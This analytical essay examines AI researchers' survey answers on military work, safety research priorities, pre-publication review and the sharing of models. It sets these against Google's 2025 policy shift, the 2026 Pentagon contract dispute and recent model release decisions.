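In June 2018, days after the Maven decision, Google promised not to pursue certain kinds of AI. The list in City AM's *Google chief executive Sundar Pichai sets out AI principles* (2018) included weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

Google dropped these pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. *Responsible AI*, which announced the new principles, does not mention the removal. It cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together on AI that "supports national security". Quartz reported that Google still committed itself to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. But Google replaced a list of forbidden uses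 with a judgement about whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, which makes it harder for employees or outsiders to show that a particular contract breaks the rules.

In 2026, the dispute shifted to whether AI companies could set any limits on military customers. The Pentagon wanted to use their models for "any lawful purpose". According to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted this language, but Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. On May 1, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes'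 *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Google's agreement includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Fortune that this wording is not enforceable against the Pentagon.

Employees objected again. At OpenAI, at least one senior employee resigned, and chief executive Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. At Google, close to 600 people signed an open letter when news of the likely deal leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May, but the company went ahead.

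Some people at Google left. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, spent two months trying to prevent the deal and later described the effort in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts. In October, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported the resignation of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer.

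Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, resigned the same month. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"; 王, 2026) summarised the BBC's interviews with both researchers. Kirsch said Google seemed to have no right to control or veto how the Pentagon used its AI. Google told the BBC that it reviews such contracts under its AI principles and has policies to prevent retaliation against staff who raise concerns. The BBC also found other employees who were preparing to leave but, as in 2018, few are known to have left compared with the number who signed.

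Employees also seem to have lost bargaining power. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, blamed layoffs and cost-cutting. She also said that Google had learned from Maven and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about the new deal. Competition matters too, since Google could point to several rivals that had accepted similar terms.

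These events cannot show whether the researchers surveyed in 2019 have changed their minds. Executives changed Google's principles and signed its contracts. The employees who protest or resign are a small, self-selected group, and those who stay silent may approve of the contracts, fear for their jobs, expect protest to fail or not know about the contracts. The contracts also don't match the survey's categories, because the military could use a general-purpose model for logistics, which many respondents supported, or for choosing targets, which most would probably have opposed. A researcher could therefore hold the same views as in 2019 and still be unsure whether to object. To measure a change of opinion, someone would have to ask the 2019 questions again, preferably of the same people.

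## What did researchers want studied, reviewed and shared?

In the 2019 survey, 68% of researchers wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, and a smaller majority wanted institutions to discuss the ethics of risky work before it is published. Most also thought researchers should share nearly everything that goes into a paper. Review and openness can conflict, most obviously over trained models.

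### More AI safety research

Zhang and colleagues described AI safety research to respondents as work to make AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. They gave three examples: making algorithms interpretable to humans, making systems cope with unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs, and matching a system's behaviour to its operator's true intentions. They then asked how much the tech industry, academia and governments should prioritise this research compared with today.

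Of the 284 people asked about safety research, 30% answered "much more" and 38% "more". Another 24% chose "about the same", 5% wanted less and 3% didn't know. Most of the support for more research came from people outside the field. Only 15% of respondents called themselves very familiar with safety research, which the survey illustrated as having worked on it. After Zhang and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, familiarity did not reliably predict wanting more of it. Men's answers were about half a point lower on the five-point scale than those of women and other respondents.

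The question was whether there should be more or less safety research than there was in 2019. A researcher could want more and still think other problems were more pressing, which may be why value alignment ranked only tenth among the 13 governance challenges.

### Has support grown since 2016?

Zhang and colleagues compared their 68% with 49% in the 2016 researcher survey and called the increase significant growth, but warned that a new definition might have caused it. The narrower 2016 definition covered research aimed primarily at minimising risks instead of improving capabilities, and only to the extent that it reduced risks more than ordinary progress would. Its examples included long-term existential risks and policy research. The 2019 team dropped both examples and described qualities that almost any engineer would want in a product, which may explain some of the extra support.

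The 2016 figure is slightly unclear. The text of Grace and colleagues' preprint gives 48%, but the rounded entries in its table (35% "more" and 12% "much more") add up to 47%, and later papers cite 49%. With 167 answers, the 95% confidence interval extends more than seven points either side, so this discrepancy matters much less than the change of definition.

Two later surveys help because they used the 2016 definition again. Grace published the newest results in October 2025, but the survey took place in October 2023.

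| Survey | Definition of safety research | Answers | Wanted it prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Original | 167 | 49% (47% or 48% in the preprint) |
| 2019 | Broader | 284 | 68% |
| 2022 | Original | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | Original | 1,329 | 70% |

Support rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022 under the same definition. The rise is about four standard errors, so opinion did shift, at least among researchers who answer surveys. The timing is less clear. Most of the change may have happened by 2019, or the broader definition used that year may have inflated the figure, and support reached that level only later.

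The difference between 2022 and 2023 is small enough to be due to chance. The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest. In 2023, half of the respondents saw an extra example about bias in AI, which did not change the results.

Each survey asked about the priority of safety research relative to its level at the time, so a flat line in this series would not mean that researchers wanted a fixed amount of it. If the field grew between 2016 and 2023, people who still answered "more" were asking for a larger field than earlier respondents had.

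Grace's surveys included a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for, not what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, up from 39% in 2016. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

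### Review before publication

The 2019 survey also asked whether machine learning institutions, including firms, governments and universities, should practise pre-publication review. This meant a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication whenever work had some chance of causing harm. The discussion had to meet three conditions:

- Informed: the lead and senior authors take part.
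- Substantive: it lasts at least an hour.
- Serious: it can change what happens, for instance by leading the authors to hold back part of the research.

This proposal is fairly modest because it does not require an outside reviewer or give anyone a veto over the authors. It also leaves open who decides whether work might cause harm, which could matter more than the length of the meeting.

The team asked respondents to consider the time such review would take researchers. Of 373 people, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed that institutions should practise it. About a third disagreed (19% somewhat and 14% strongly), and 6% didn't know.

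The question had no neutral option, so people without a firm view had to lean one way or choose "I don't know". On the survey's military questions, which did have a midpoint, between 14% and 36% chose it. The largest group on the question without a midpoint was the 39% who only somewhat agreed. If a third of them had chosen a midpoint instead, support would have fallen below half.

In the abstract of their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that a "strong majority" favoured both more safety research and pre-publication review. In their 2022 extended abstract, they kept "strong majority" for safety research but wrote "a majority" for review, which is more accurate. The majority for review is also more vulnerable to response bias than the majority against autonomous weapons. It would disappear if fewer than about 48% of the researchers who did not respond supported review.

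People who knew more about safety research, or wanted more of it, were more likely to support pre-publication review. With both factors in the regression, each step up the prioritisation scale was associated with about a quarter of a point more support on a scale from −2 to 2, and each step up in familiarity with about 0.15 points more. Both results were statistically significant. Thinking about how AI can go wrong may make people more willing to pause before publishing, but a general inclination towards caution could equally explain why people favoured both safety research and review.

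### What should researchers share?

The same 373 people rated how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. The scale ran from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). A 3 meant the field should encourage sharing, and a 4 meant researchers "need a very strong reason not to share".

| Component | Mean | Must be shared every time | Very strong reason needed not to share |
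|---|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 | 84% | 11% |
| Results | 4.63 | 74% | 19% |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 66% | 21% |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | not published | not published |
| Code | 3.74 | 27% | 31% |
| Training data | 3.54 | 16% | 40% |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 22% | 31% |

Researchers' support for sharing dropped most clearly between algorithms and code, by about five standard errors. They felt more strongly about sharing what a reader needs to understand a paper than what a reader needs to reproduce it. Support for sharing training data and trained models was too close to rank one above the other.

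Zhang and colleagues concluded that researchers wanted the sharing of code, data and models "encouraged but not required". The averages suggest this, but the full distribution suggests stronger support for sharing. For each of the three, more than half of respondents chose one of the top two answers, meaning that researchers should share by default and need at least a very strong reason not to. The paper also gives 22%, the figure for trained models, as the lowest percentage of respondents who wanted sharing to be compulsory, but the figure for training data was 16%.

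Academics scored trained models at 3.54 and industry researchers at 3.05. That gap is just over two standard errors, but Zhang and colleagues reported no significant differences between the two groups. The differences by region were larger. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave trained models 4.04, compared with 3.29 for Europe and 3.16 for North America. The groups had only 34 to 45 people each, but the difference between Asia and North America is nearly four standard errors. The 18 respondents educated in China averaged 3.67, which is not reliably different from the American-educated group's 3.25, so the regional difference doesn't clearly connect to the later success of Chinese open models.

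### Can someone favour both openness and review?

Since 84% of respondents thought high-level methods must be shared every time and about 60% supported review, at least 44% must have held both views.

Support for review and support for sharing are compatible in most cases. For example, a team that builds a system for generating fake video could publish its method and results but keep the trained model private. A review would be the natural place to decide whether there is a "very strong reason" to withhold the model. Respondents may also have been thinking of an ordinary paper when they answered the question on sharing, since it did not mention harm, whereas the question on review specified research that might cause harm.

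A real conflict arises when the dangerous part is something a respondent thinks researchers must always share, because under the survey's definition a serious review must be able to end in withholding something. For most respondents, the part that must be shared would be the basic idea, such as a simple attack that works against many AI systems. For the 22% who wanted trained models shared every time, it would include the model itself.

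Familiarity with safety research and support for more of it did not predict views on openness. This is only weak evidence that safety-minded researchers were no keener on secrecy than their colleagues, because the test averaged each person's ratings of three randomly chosen components. It mixed high-level methods, which almost everyone wanted shared, with trained models, on which people disagreed. Safety-minded researchers could therefore have been more cautious about models without the test detecting it.

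### GPT-2 and the NeurIPS impact statements

Respondents answered during a dispute over whether to share models that could be misused. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passages of text, but released only a smaller version, citing the risk of malicious use. It published the full model about eight months later, after the survey had closed. This staged release gave OpenAI and others time to look for misuse. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), OpenAI did not release the weights of another language model until gpt-oss. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

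In 2020, NeurIPS tried a different approach, requiring authors to submit a statement of their work's broader impact and rejecting four papers on ethical grounds after consulting ethics advisers. These statements come later than the review described in the survey, because authors write them when the research is finished and may already have put the paper online.

NeurIPS required the separate statement for only one year. In 2021 it moved the question into a checklist, where authors also answer questions about sharing code and data. Later versions include a question about safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. The checklist therefore covers both openness and caution, but ticking a box takes authors much less effort than discussing the question for an hour.

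### Releasing models in 2026

The stakes of sharing a trained model have risen since 2019 because models can do far more. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall every copy or ensure that each one gets safety updates. A review before release is therefore the last chance to prevent harm, whereas a company that keeps the weights can correct some mistakes later.

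*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) illustrates the choice. In it, Anthropic announced two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic thus controls the risk by restricting access, and outsiders have to rely largely on its judgement about who should get which version.

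The Chinese company Moonshot changed the model instead. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That was still far above the previous model's 33%. The weights became public on November 4, so people who download them can train the model further and perhaps restore some of what Moonshot took out.

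By the survey's scale, Moonshot shared the trained model and Anthropic did not. Both companies took precautions against misuse, so they differ more in what they can still do about harm after release than in whether they think about it.

Keeping the weights private also has drawbacks. Some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the weights, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), and outsiders can use the weights to check a developer's claims. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, so few academics could build their own. Open weights alone are not enough to reproduce the training, which also requires the data and code. The survey's respondents were least likely to insist on sharing the data.

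*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise that comes close to combining the majority views of 2019. Developers would release models in tiers, with the degree of openness based on a model's demonstrated safety and the risks of its context. This keeps openness as an option but makes it depend on a review. Setting the standard of proof is the difficult part. The 2025 safety report described broad agreement that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger from already available models and other technologies. By that measure, a model that would have been too risky to release first might be acceptable once several similar ones are available.

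### Do researchers still favour open models?

No recent survey seems to have asked AI researchers specifically about releasing model weights. The closest evidence comes from a mid-2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which most respondents agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source". The team deliberately left "open-source" undefined and cautioned that the answers depend on how respondents understood it. Strictly, the term covers the training data and code as well as the weights, but many people use it for any model they can download. The statement also made no exception for dangerous models, and the respondents had all posted papers in an open online archive, so they may like openness more than most.

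The public campaign for open weights is poor evidence of what researchers think. In a 2026 letter, Microsoft argued that open-weight models make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that chip companies such as Nvidia gain from every additional model that creates demand for their products. It described Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, as the industry's clearest public sceptic. Each of these companies has a commercial interest in its position, and its employees may not share that position.
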